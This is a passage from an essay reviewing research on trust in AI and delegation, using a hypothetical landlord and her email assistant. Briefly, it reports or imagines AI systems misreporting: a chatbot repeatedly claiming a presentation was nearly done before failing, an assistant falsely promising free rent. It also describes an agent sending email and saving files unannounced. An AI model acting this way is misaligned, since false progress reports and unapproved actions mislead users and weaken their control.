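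An observer who saw her choose the tool also couldn't tell whether she feared betrayal or expected a bigger loss. Suppose she would feel no betrayal, but a more capable agent could do more damage, so that a failure would mean a loss of 40 instead of 10. The agent's value would again be 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. The second fear is easier to justify, because an assistant that can negotiate with tenants can promise them more than one that only books plumbers can.

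She also wouldn't necessarily avoid an agent merely because she doesn't know how reliable it is. Suppose she thinks its success rate is equally likely to be 80% or 100%. With a betrayal cost of 30, the agent is worth 0 to her in the first case and 10 in the second. The average is 5, the same as if she knew its success rate was 90%. But many people dislike unknown odds, and Delle Foglie and colleagues found that this attitude also affected trust. Users of an erratic system seldom know its odds of success, so some of what looks like fear of betrayal may be discomfort at not knowing them.

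Vanneste and Puranam conclude that making an AI system seem more agentic can raise or lower trust. They suggest that developers adjust how agentic a system seems to suit the situation. Making it seem less agentic could help where people avoid a useful system because they fear betrayal, and designers could use the same effects to reduce trust where people rely on a system too much. This advice is sensible if the theory is right, but because the theory allows trust to move in either direction, it is hard to test without measuring perceived ability and expected betrayal separately. The Iris experiment doesn't measure them separately, and Iris had not let anyone down, since another driver clearly caused the crash.

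### When a smarter system seems more dangerous

The most direct evidence that trust and fear can rise together comes from nine studies with nearly 4,000 people in the United Kingdom. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) varied how intelligent an AI system was said to be and asked people how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected it to be.

Myers and Everett began from the orthogonality thesis, a philosophical claim that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. If so, you can't infer whether a system means well from its intelligence alone. A chess computer, for example, doesn't start to care about hungry people when it gets better at chess. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that a sufficiently rational agent would recognise moral reasons and act on them. Myers and Everett left this dispute open and studied what people who have probably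 never heard of it assume.

In several of the studies, participants read about an imaginary system called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that experts had found OmegaAI or Tom extremely intelligent, and others read the opposite. In other studies, OmegaAI became superintelligent through a sudden breakthrough in machine learning, or Tom became superintelligent by taking a pill.

People generally expected the more intelligent system to be more moral. This could be reasonable if they only meant that it would know more about human morality. So in three of the studies, Myers and Everett separated moral knowledge from moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals were. People still expected a smarter AI to be more motivated to do good, though intelligence had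 a larger effect on how much they expected it to know about morality.

People who infer good intentions from an AI system's intelligence may often be right today. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable systems tend to agree better with human moral judgements, which they attribute largely to developers' work on safety training. The same inference would therefore mislead people about a capable system whose developer had skipped that work.

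Participants fairly consistently trusted the more intelligent AI more, but they did not consistently see it as more dangerous. The table compares their views of the more and less intelligent AI, with averages out of 7 for the first two studies.

| What participants read about | Trust | Perceived danger |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' forecasts that AI in general will, or will not, surpass humans | Higher (3.80 against 3.26) | Higher (5.08 against 4.05) |
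| OmegaAI succeeding or failing at vaccine research | Higher (4.63 against 3.10) | Slightly lower (4.07 against 4.39), but inconclusive |
| OmegaAI with high or low general intelligence | Higher | No difference |
| OmegaAI before and after a leap in general intelligence | Higher | No fall |
| OmegaAI, good or bad at achieving its goals | Higher | No difference |
| OmegaAI before and after a leap in its ability to achieve goals | Higher | Slightly lower, on weak evidence |
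| The same kind of leap, with participants asked directly what it would change | Higher | Higher |

In two further studies, OmegaAI seemed more dangerous after its intelligence leapt, while a leap in its morality made it seem more trustworthy.

The first and last rows of the table give the best evidence that people can feel both trust and fear. In the last study, people expected the leap in intelligence to make the AI more trustworthy (by 0.78 standard deviations) and more dangerous (by 0.46). Asking directly about change may have encouraged them to think of every way a superintelligent system would differ from a stupid one. Participants in the first study also read forecasts that AI would overtake humans, possibly far sooner than they expected, which could alarm them for reasons that have little to do with intelligence itself. In the vaccine study, by contrast, people learned that the AI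 had done something plainly useful, and they did not find the successful version more dangerous. Perhaps people fear intelligence mainly when they can't tell what it will be used for.

Average ratings can also mislead about what individuals feel. In the first study, readers of the optimistic forecast gave average ratings 0.54 points higher for trust and 1.03 points higher for danger than readers of the pessimistic one. The averages would be the same if the optimistic forecast had raised only trust, by 1.08 points, in half its readers and only fear, by 2.06 points, in the other half. In that case, some people would have become more trusting and others more fearful, but nobody would have become both. We would need evidence about individuals to show that seeing a mind in a system makes the same person both trust and fear it.

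The last study also suggests why people sometimes feel safer with a clever machine. Participants who expected the leap in intelligence to improve the system's moral motivation expected a larger gain in trust and a smaller rise in danger. Among people who expected the same change in motivation, those who expected a greater gain in moral knowledge expected slightly less trust. A machine that knows what people consider wrong but doesn't care may be worse than one that doesn't know, because it can more easily hide what it is doing.

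This fits the earlier evidence that people care about a system's aims as well as its ability. It also explains the mixture of trust and fear more simply than betrayal does. A more able system can do more good or more harm, so people who are unsure of its aims have reason for both more hope and more fear.

Myers and Everett told participants to assume that the experts' assessments were entirely correct. OmegaAI was either consistently clever or consistently stupid, so the studies did not test an erratic system. No participant used OmegaAI or stood to lose anything by trusting it. When participants called it dangerous, they may also have been thinking of what bad people could do with it, which is unrelated to feeling betrayed by it.

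### Gods, thieves and faces that are almost human

People's own descriptions of AI give another view of this mixture. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ..." They collected answers over 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and kept 11,790. They grouped similar answers with software, refined the groups by hand, and identified 20 common metaphors. They also used language models to estimate how human-like, warm and competent each answer made AI sound.

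Most of the metaphors presented AI as warm and competent, and over the period they became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer. Among the common metaphors, "god", "brain" and "thief" best predicted trust and willingness to use AI. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less.

Cheng and colleagues measured trust and willingness to use AI, not fear, so their results can't show whether people who called AI a god also feared it, as people have often feared their gods. Each person gave only one metaphor, which left little room for mixed feelings. Someone who thought of AI as a brilliant assistant on some days and a burglar on others had to pick one.

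People who compare AI to a thief seem to credit it with agency, since a thief plans, acts and needs some skill, yet they trust it less. Some may have been thinking of companies that train AI on other people's work without paying, in which case the metaphor is more about the developer than the machine. Either way, seeing agency in AI does not lead to trust when people think that it, or its maker, has bad intentions.

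The metaphors and the impressions measured from them accounted for 21% of the variation in trust, a fair amount for a single sentence, but most of the variation remains unexplained. Seeing AI as human-like can evidently go with more trust or less. Cheng and colleagues also found that women were more likely than men to anthropomorphise AI, although other survey evidence suggests that women trust it less. Older people and people of colour also anthropomorphised AI more, but tended to trust it more.

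People may also fear a system because it seems eerie. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, until they look almost human and suddenly seem repellent. He expected robots that look fully human to be likeable again, and called the dip the uncanny valley. If the dip also lowers trust, a developer could reduce trust in a system by making it more human-like.

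*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust. Many found that the effect reduced trust, but others found no significant effect. Most used still pictures or imaginary situations and measured self-reported trust. Some never produced an uncanny valley, so they couldn't show how it affects trust. To demonstrate one, researchers need agents at several levels of human-likeness, separate ratings of how human and how eerie they seem, and a clear dip among those that are nearly human. Testing a single unpleasant robot isn't enough, because people may dislike it for other reasons, such as looking ill or dead.

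The review describes an experiment by Kulms and Kopp (2019) in which people reported more trust in an adviser that looked more human, but whether they followed its advice depended on how good the advice was. Someone might likewise call an adviser creepy and still take its advice.

Nadia's assistant has no face, so the uncanny valley in Mori's sense can't explain why she is nervous about it. But Alipour and colleagues mention a related problem that could affect it, which is that people may expect human behaviour from an agent that seems very human and lose trust when it falls short. An assistant that writes very tactfully about a tenant's bereavement and then demands that the tenant pay the dead man's rent might seem strange in this way, even in plain text.

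### What people do after a mistake

Some evidence from two well-known sets of experiments doesn't favour the theory that failures by an apparent agent feel like betrayal. If the theory is right, people should turn against a human-like system faster than against a plain one.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people chose whether to bet on the forecasts of a statistical model or those of a human, for example about how well business students would do. The model was the better forecaster. Participants who had first watched it make predictions, including some mistakes, had less confidence in it and were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't watched it. This happened even when they had also seen it do better than the human. People lost confidence more quickly in the model than in a human who had made the same mistake.

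Disappointment is a more likely explanation than betrayal, because the model had no name, face or apparent intentions. People probably expect a calculation to be exact, whereas they expect other people to make mistakes and learn from them. Participants did think that people were better at learning from mistakes. Their disappointment left them worse off, because the model was still the better choice.

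In *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016), participants received advice from a computer, an animated character or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust declined less when the adviser was more human-like, and the difference was larger when participants were more uncertain. When the advisers tried to repair trust in a human way, the differences between them largely disappeared.

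Together these experiments suggest that human-likeness can protect a system from the harsh judgement that people pass on machines. If people felt every failure of a human-like system as a betrayal, one would expect nearly the opposite. Whether this protection helps people depends on how good the system is. In the first set of experiments, people gave up too soon on a good model, and a human-like manner might have helped them. In the second, a human-like manner kept people trusting an adviser even as its advice got worse.

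The theory can survive if mistakes differ from betrayals. People feel betrayed when they think somebody could have done right by them and chose not to. An adviser whose answers become less accurate rarely provokes that feeling, because it may seem to be doing its best while tired, confused or out of its depth. Everett and colleagues similarly distinguish trust in performance from trust in morals. Human-likeness might make people more forgiving of failures of skill and less forgiving of apparent bad faith. That would fit the importance of moral motivation in Myers and Everett's last study, but none of these experiments compared the two kinds of failure in the same system.

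Nadia could easily meet both. If the assistant copies the wrong figure into a rent demand, its friendly manner may help her shrug it off as a slip. If it falsely tells the tenant that she has approved a month's free rent, she may take that as a lie, and its earlier friendliness could make it worse. Software can produce both emails in much the same way, without any intent behind either. Her reaction would depend on what she believed about the assistant's intentions, and one false sentence in a polite email would be weak evidence of them.

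## From trusting an AI system to letting it act and decide

After the email about free rent, Nadia has to decide again what her assistant may do without her. Her opinion of the assistant matters, but so do the time she would save and the damage a bad email could do. She may also simply dislike letting emails go out before she has checked them.

An AI system can have increasing degrees of authority over a task, from doing it to leading it to having the final say. The assistant does the task when it writes a reply. It leads when it decides which tenants need a reply and what to offer them. It has the final say when its offer goes to a tenant without anyone's approval. Nadia could let the assistant write every reply and still approve each one before it goes out.

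### What people say they would hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, using 45 hypothetical tasks from nine areas of life. Each person rated one task from each area on how much of it they would want an AI agent to do, how far the agent should lead if it worked with a person, and how much they trusted it to complete the task. The researchers didn't ask for a rating of final authority, but some people raised it when they described in their own words how the AI should do the task.

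People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%, but their answers depended heavily on the task. They wanted it to do everything in 25% of communication cases, 11% of professional work cases and 10% of mental health cases. In mental health, they wanted no AI at all in 32% of cases. Nadia's emails are both communication and professional work, so these averages don't show how much she would want the AI to do.

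Trust was strongly linked to willingness to hand a task over. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation, also on a five-point scale. By this estimate, if Nadia's trust rose by two points, she would want about one step more automation, such as "a lot" of the task instead of "a moderate amount". People also wanted more automation when they wanted the AI to lead, had already used AI for the same task or expected to save money. They wanted less when they worried that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling. Privacy concerns and general attitudes to AI made no reliable difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

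This is the most direct evidence that trust and permission go together, but it is weaker than it looks from the numbers. No one in the survey actually gave an agent access to anything. Each person answered both questions about the same imagined task, moments apart, and someone who wants to be rid of a chore may persuade themselves that the AI can do it.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer bounded autonomy, in which an AI system does much of the work while people stay involved and keep control of important decisions. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". In 66% of the 2,156 written answers the researchers could classify, participants asked the AI to help or advise. In 48% they asked it to do the task itself, and in 26% they asked for both. But they explicitly kept a right to review, approve or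 override in only 8.8% of the answers.

That figure is low for a supposedly general preference. Some people may have taken approval for granted, since the question was about how the AI should do the task, not who should approve the result. People who wanted no AI didn't get the question, and they might have insisted most on human control. The survey gives good evidence that people want AI both to help them and to carry out tasks, but much weaker evidence that most want to approve the result.

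### Belief in accuracy and the choice to delegate

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, observed actual choices and paid a bonus of up to £3 for good performance. Their 240 participants each did ten rounds of checking grammar, ten of planning a day's travel and ten of answering questions about pictures. In every round, they could answer themselves or let an AI answer for them. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After each round, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

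People delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. In the analysis that included both, an extra 10 points of believed accuracy (out of 100) was associated with about 21% higher odds of delegating, and an extra 10 points of self-confidence with about 14% lower odds. People who initially said they generally trusted automation also delegated more. So stated trust can predict whether people delegate, at least when the decision is small and the question is whether the AI will be right.

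Their beliefs adjusted slowly, however. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of each step:

step = (outcome − belief before the outcome) / (weight of the starting belief + number of outcomes so far)

The outcome is 1 if the AI is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weight is the number of earlier observations the starting belief is worth. Suppose Nadia thinks her assistant has a 70% chance of answering correctly, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen ten answers, seven of them right. If the next answer is wrong, the step is (0 − 0.70) / (10 + 1), or about −0.064, so Bayes' rule lowers her estimate from 70% to 63.6%. The participants moved only about half as far as the rule required, which would leave her estimate at 66.8%.

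The gap grows as the evidence builds up. If Nadia sees ten answers and only three are right, she should combine them with her starting belief of 70%, which counts as seven right out of ten. That makes ten right out of twenty, so she should now believe 50%. Moving only half as far leaves her at 60%. If the assistant's real accuracy is 30%, her estimate is still twice as high as it should be.

The "half" depends on the weight, which the researchers calculated from what participants said they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. So people moved about half as far as their own predictions implied, and they may have exaggerated how much one answer would sway them. The researchers couldn't use some predictions, such as those from participants who expected to think better of the AI after a mistake, so the strictest analysis covered only 3,430 updates. Looser analyses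 gave nearly the same result.

People also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task with 10 points more confidence in the AI began the next with about 3 points more. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a mistake, because a rational user would start afresh with an unrelated task. That seems too strict, since a system's skills may well be correlated, and someone who knows nothing else about its travel planning can reasonably judge it partly by its grammar. But the carry-over misled people in this experiment, and it could mislead Nadia too if the AI's good record with repair appointments made her more confident in how it handles disputes over deposits.

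Delegation here meant letting an AI answer one question, not giving it lasting permission. Everyone saw the right answer immediately, whereas Nadia would often have to wait for a tenant to complain before she learned of a mistake.

### Permission to do a task and permission to finish it

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech as they completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can send emails, change files and run commands on a computer. All of the students had used chatbots, but none had used an agent of this kind. After each task, they rated how well it had gone, how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The averages are out of 5.

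| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing a preview, and all 20 students raised this when the researchers asked what had been confusing or risky. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent acted without authorisation, even though it did the job competently.

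But the students had told the agent to send the email, as their task required. One student admitted this but insisted that the agent should still have stopped for a person to review the message. The agent had followed its instructions, but the students had asked it to do the whole task without meaning to give up the final say. Nadia could make the same mistake by writing "deal with Mr Novak's deposit" and expecting to see a draft.

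The researchers attribute the lost trust to the missing confirmation rather than to errors, and the comments support this. The ratings don't fully separate the two, because the email also had the lowest score for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect a mediocre email. No one rated regret either; the researchers inferred it from comments that praised the result but objected to the act. All the students did the tasks in the same order, which makes the tasks harder to compare. An agent that showed a draft first might have drawn no complaints.

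In a milder case, eight students in the scheduling task were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file on the computer without telling them. The file did no harm, but the students apparently didn't know what else the agent might do.

Pochampally and colleagues suspect that people want to approve actions that are irreversible and visible to others. The size of the stakes doesn't explain the students' reactions. Submitting the wrong version of an assignment could hurt a student's grade, yet few students wanted the agent to ask before checking their files, and they would still submit the assignment themselves whatever it concluded. An email to a professor has lower stakes but can't be taken back. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differed in other ways, so the study can't show which difference mattered.

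Afterwards, 14 of the 20 rated OpenClaw more capable than ordinary chatbots and 18 rated it riskier, so at least 12 rated it both. This overlap is better evidence of mixed feelings in the same person than separate averages for trust and danger.

### What kind of risk a task carries

The meta-analysis by Miederer also suggests that the kind of risk matters. It compared automated with human agents in customer service and sorted tasks by risk. Functional risk means the result may fall short, as with financial advice. Psychological risk means the customer's comfort or self-esteem may suffer, as when a pupil gives a tutor a wrong answer. Social risk means the customer may lose face in front of bystanders.

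Customers generally see automated agents as less competent than human ones. The figures below measure this gap. The closer a figure is to zero, the smaller the gap.

| Kind of risk | Tasks without it | Tasks with it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | −0.167 | −0.057 |
| Psychological | −0.163 | 0.026 (not reliable) |
| Social | −0.141 | −0.418 |

The machines' disadvantage shrank when the result might fall short, which Miederer attributes to people expecting machines to be steady. It disappeared when the customer's self-esteem was at risk, which he or she attributes to customers believing that a machine can't judge them. With bystanders present, the disadvantage was about three times as large, perhaps because people who fumble in public blame the machine.

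These figures measure how competent an agent seems rather than what customers let it do. They also compare results across studies whose tasks differed in more than their risks. If people delegate according to perceived competence, they should be more willing to give a machine a tax calculation or an embarrassing question than a task they must do with others watching, but the figures support this only as an inference. The students' unease about the email may have been partly social, since a professor would judge them by it, although a professor who reads an email later is not a bystander in Miederer's sense.

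### How permission changes with use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's agents, including Claude Code, which writes software. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it act without asking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

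Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a third-party summary, puts the interruption rate at 5% for people with about ten sessions and about 9% for experienced users. The rise in automatic approval may explain this. People who approve every step can stop the agent by saying no, so they have little need to interrupt it. Once they stop approving each step, they have to watch the agent and interrupt it when something looks wrong. If this explanation is right, experienced users supervised the agent differently, and the approval figure alone would exaggerate how much control they had given up.

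The figures could mean that people learn to trust the agent and then give it more authority, or merely that they get tired of approving each action. Experienced users may also differ from new ones, because people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. And programmers can usually test code and undo changes to it, so the figures may not apply to Nadia's emails, which she can't unsend.

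Some people rely on AI for years without ever trusting it. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Google, interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. A medical student whose chatbot had invented a figure in its investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Another participant, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot because she felt it had made her more capable in the rest of her life.

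The researchers argue that feeling more capable explains such behaviour better than trust does. Their sample is biased towards that conclusion, because they recruited people who used chatbots every day, which excluded anyone who had stopped after a bad error. Even so, the medical student is a clear case of reliance without trust.

### Having the final say in name only

A person can also keep the final say but rarely use it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which people controlled a simulated armed drone. The first had 135 participants and the second had 423, according to the Houston Herald. Participants briefly saw pictures of targets marked as friend or foe, then quickly decided whether to fire at each one. A robot gave a second opinion. The researchers had warned participants that the robot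 could be wrong, but not that its advice was random.

Holbrook and colleagues found that participants reversed their judgement in about 58% of disagreements with the robot in the first experiment and about 67% in the second.

People who are usually right will make more mistakes if they defer to random advice. Suppose someone identifies 70% of the targets correctly. Because the robot disagrees at random, about 70% of the answers it contradicts will be right. If she reverses all of those answers, only about 30% of them will be right, and some of the wrong ones will be decisions to kill civilians.

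Participants weren't necessarily foolish, since they had seen the pictures only briefly and could reasonably expect a military adviser to do better than chance. They also knew that nobody would die. But in this simulation, giving a human the final say on every decision didn't reliably guard against bad advice.

These experiments also varied how human the robot seemed. In the first, a robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. In the second, which used virtual robots, people trusted the most human-like version modestly more than the least human-like one. People had a strong tendency to defer to every version, and human-likeness slightly increased it.

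Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers on ethical decisions in a military setting, were more sceptical of machines. They often questioned whether a robot understood morality at all, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those the robot advised mentioned following it blindly, but few people would describe themselves that way, and Holbrook and colleagues' participants might not have done so either. Participants in the two studies also faced different questions. Recognising a target looks like a matter of skill, on which a machine might know better, but people most doubt a machine's judgement on moral dilemmas.

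### Where personality comes in

Of these researchers, only Holbrook and colleagues both varied how human-like a system was and recorded whether people deferred to it, and they studied advice rather than permission to act. Wheeler and colleagues deliberately removed personality. They illustrated each task with a picture that left out the agent, to avoid suggesting what it looked like. Biswas and colleagues varied the AI's accuracy, and Pochampally and colleagues varied the task. Both Anthropic and Beacock and colleagues studied people using systems they had chosen themselves. The systems' manner may have varied, but nobody controlled it.

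The trust game was the other experiment that varied a chatbot's manner and had real stakes. Human-like design didn't lead people to entrust more money to the chatbot. Sharing points with a chatbot differs from giving it access to a mailbox, but the result doesn't support the idea that people give more authority to a charming AI system.

An AI system's personality might still lead people to give it more authority, in two steps. A pleasant manner sometimes makes a system's answers seem more accurate, as a synthetic voice did in Cohn and colleagues' experiment, and Biswas and colleagues found that people delegate more to a system they think is more accurate. But the voice had a small effect, and a small change in belief might not alter anyone's decision. None of these studies followed the same people through both steps. Personality could also make people delegate less, if a system that seems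 to make choices provokes betrayal aversion.

### When it pays to skip the review

Whether a change in trust alters a permission depends on where the decision changes. Suppose that reviewing one of the assistant's replies takes Nadia 5 minutes and catches every error, while an error she misses costs her 120 minutes of apologies and corrections. Then:

average cost of skipping the review = error rate × 120 minutes

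Skipping pays only if this is less than 5 minutes, so the error rate must be below 5/120, or about 4.2%.

Nadia believes that the assistant gets 2% of its replies wrong. At that rate, she expects to lose an average of 2.4 minutes per reply to errors if she skips review, which would save her 2.6 minutes overall. But if the true rate is 8%, errors take up 9.6 minutes per reply, and skipping review leaves her 4.6 minutes worse off on each. With ten replies a day, she would lose about three-quarters of an hour while believing that she was saving nearly half an hour. If she instead believed the rate was 8% when it was 2%, she would review everything and waste only 2.6 minutes per reply.

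A charming manner would change her decision only if it moved her estimate past 4.2%. If it lowered her estimate from 8% to 5%, she would trust the assistant more but still review its replies. She would stop reviewing them if her estimate fell from 5% to 4%, even though her trust had hardly changed. An experiment could therefore find that personality affects trust but not permission simply because most participants were far from the point where their decision would change.

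Slow learning makes Nadia's mistake last longer. Suppose she holds her belief as firmly as if she had seen two errors in 100 replies. She skips the next 100 reviews, and eight replies go wrong. Bayes' rule would put the error rate at 10 in 200, or 5%, so she should start reviewing again. If she raises her estimate only half as far, from 2% to 3.5%, she keeps skipping reviews, although she has already lost more than seven and a half hours. This example assumes that people are this slow to revise beliefs about rare errors, which Biswas and colleagues didn't test. It also assumes that she hears about all eight errors, but a tenant who receives a month's free rent by mistake may not mention it.

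The 4.2% limit depends on the other two numbers. If a wrong email led to a legal dispute that took 1,200 minutes, she should skip the review only if fewer than about 0.4% of replies were wrong. If her review caught only half the errors, the limit would double to 8.3%. If 8% of replies were actually wrong, such a review would not quite be worth her time, and she would do better to review more carefully or not at all. People who give way as readily as the drone operators did may be doing similarly ineffective reviews.

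She can also decide separately for each kind of reply. Suppose that 80% of the replies concern appointments and 20% concern money, and that the assistant gets 1% of the appointment replies and 10% of the money replies wrong. Reviewing everything takes her 5 minutes a reply. If she reviews nothing, she loses an average of 3.4 minutes a reply, because only 2.8% of all replies are wrong. If she reviews only the replies about money, the average falls to 2.0 minutes.

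## Whether perceived personality predicts what a system will do

Nadia can use the assistant's error rate to decide how much to review only for kinds of message she has seen many times. The first time a tenant threatens to sue, she has no such rate, so she may rely on her impression that the assistant is cautious and expect it to promise nothing until she has looked at the lease. People often decide what to leave to a new colleague in this way. This is reasonable if those who sound cautious also act cautiously, but otherwise she would be giving the assistant authority because of its writing style.

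In making her forecast, she is assuming that the assistant has fairly stable dispositions, so that its conduct in one situation is a guide to its conduct in another. She is also assuming that her impression matches those dispositions. Either or both assumptions could be wrong. For example, a system could have a very stable character that nobody can read from its emails.

### How training gives a model a character

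Developers try to build stable dispositions into their models. Anthropic has published a constitution describing the character it wants its model Claude to have, and OpenAI has a comparable document called the Model Spec.

Anthropic's persona selection model, an idea it credits to several earlier writers, describes how training can produce a character. In the first phase of training, a language model learns to predict how a document continues. Continuing a novel well requires predicting what a timid or a boastful character would say, so the model learns to imitate many kinds of people. Developers then give the model a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and have it write the Assistant's lines. Further training settles what kind of character the Assistant is. On this account, the character's traits largely determine how the assistant behaves.

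If training teaches a model to play a character rather than follow separate rules, good conduct in one area should be some evidence of good conduct in another. Suppose training rewards a model for admitting that it doesn't know when a plumber will come. If the model has learned to play an honest character, it should also admit when it doesn't know the size of a deposit, whereas a model that has learned only a rule about plumbers might make up an amount. Traits can also have side effects that users wouldn't expect, as when training models to sound warmer made them less accurate.

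While a model produces text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who identified "persona vectors", patterns in the activations that correspond to tendencies such as sycophancy. Researchers can strengthen or weaken these patterns while the model is running.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extracted activation patterns for a wide range of character types from several models, then looked for the direction along which the characters differed most. A direction is a set of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a single number, which in this case measures how close the model is to its usual Assistant character.

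Such a direction supports the idea that a persona is more than wording. But models can drift out of the Assistant character, especially in long or emotional conversations, so Lu and colleagues also developed a way to keep them in it. Nadia's assistant might stay in character through three hundred messages about boilers and then drift out of it during a long argument with a distressed tenant. She can't see the model's activations, so she would have to notice the change in its drafts.

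### Why character might matter as systems gain authority

MacAskill and Davidson (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *The importance of AI character* that choosing AI systems' characters well is among the most valuable things people can do today. They define character as a set of stable dispositions that shapes how an agent handles choices, ambiguity and conflicting considerations in situations that matter ethically. Character in this sense belongs to the whole system, including the instructions and filters around the model, and needn't resemble a human personality. Even a system that rigidly followed fixed rules would have a character.

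They expect AI systems to advise leaders, draft laws and run organisations, often with missing or contradictory instructions. One of their historical comparisons is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 received an alert that American missiles were on their way. Protocol required him to report a strike, but he correctly judged that it was a false alarm and didn't pass it on. In one imagined case, a general planning a coup tells the AI system managing a new regiment to make the regiment loyal to him alone. A system trained to follow any instruction that no rule forbids might comply, while another might refuse and report him.

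MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the objection that developers and users will leave a system's character little influence over what it does. Companies have to sell what customers want, and a user who dislikes a system's scruples can ignore them, rewrite its instructions or split a task into innocent-looking pieces. They reply that companies with very different cultures already succeed, and that people often hand over tasks without knowing exactly what they want. Market pressure also has little influence on how systems behave in a constitutional crisis, because such crises are so rare. The effects of early choices may last, since the first systems people use will shape what they expect of later ones.

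These replies are persuasive about how much character could matter, but they don't establish that anyone can predict conduct from it. MacAskill and Davidson define character as stable, so they assume the stability that Nadia would need to check. The only evidence they give on whether character training carries over to new situations is that alignment researchers have told them it has helped. They also think character would matter most in rare emergencies, where an observer has the least earlier behaviour to judge from.

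Some experimental evidence connects a model's personality to its behavior. *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of three OpenAI models in which agreeableness was the main trait that promoted cooperation and the other traits had little influence. This suggests that developers can change a model's behavior by changing a trait, but it is less useful to someone choosing between the unmodified models. In the study itself, *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 4.24 out of 5 on a questionnaire measure of agreeableness, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 both averaged 4.27. With scores this close, a user can hardly rely on the questionnaire to decide which model to trust with a negotiation.

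### Whether a model's answers match its behaviour

The most direct tests of prediction compare what models report about themselves with what they do. Han and colleagues gave 12 language models two questionnaires written for people. One measured the "Big Five" traits, which Rahman and Desai varied in their chatbot, and the other measured self-regulation (roughly, the capacity to control oneself and pursue goals). The models then did tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, they were told that some of 32 cards would win points and others would lose them, and they chose how many to turn over. To measure sycophancy, the researchers had each model answer a moral dilemma, showed it the same dilemma with a user's contrary opinion, and recorded whether it changed its answer. Other tasks measured social bias and how well a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

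About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce around 5% at the usual threshold, so the answers probably had some connection with behaviour. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, so using the human pattern to predict whether a trait would raise or lower risk-taking, for example, would be about as accurate as guessing at random.

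The larger models did somewhat better. Of all links, significant or not, 64% had the same direction as in humans for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen model. Only the Qwen figure was reliably above chance. All of these models are at least a year old, and the researchers left out models that reason at length before answering, so newer systems might behave differently.

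Han and colleagues also instructed models to be agreeable. The models' questionnaire answers changed sharply, but their tendency to defer to a user's opinion changed only a little, and inconsistently across three wordings of the instruction. This seems to conflict with the cooperation study. Perhaps instructing a model to be agreeable is close to instructing it to cooperate, but doesn't specify what an agreeable person should say about a moral dilemma. In any case, a model can show a trait in its self-descriptions and some of its behavior without showing it everywhere.

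A fair objection to using the Big Five for this purpose is that the traits are deliberately broad, and even in people they seldom correlate with a specific act by more than about 0.20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the same research group, addressed this objection by comparing Big Five questions with questions about the specific behaviour being tested, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game. The researchers tested 11 models, slightly varying each model's settings and instructions to see whether its answers and behaviour changed together. They first put the questions and the task in the same conversation and found the following correlations.

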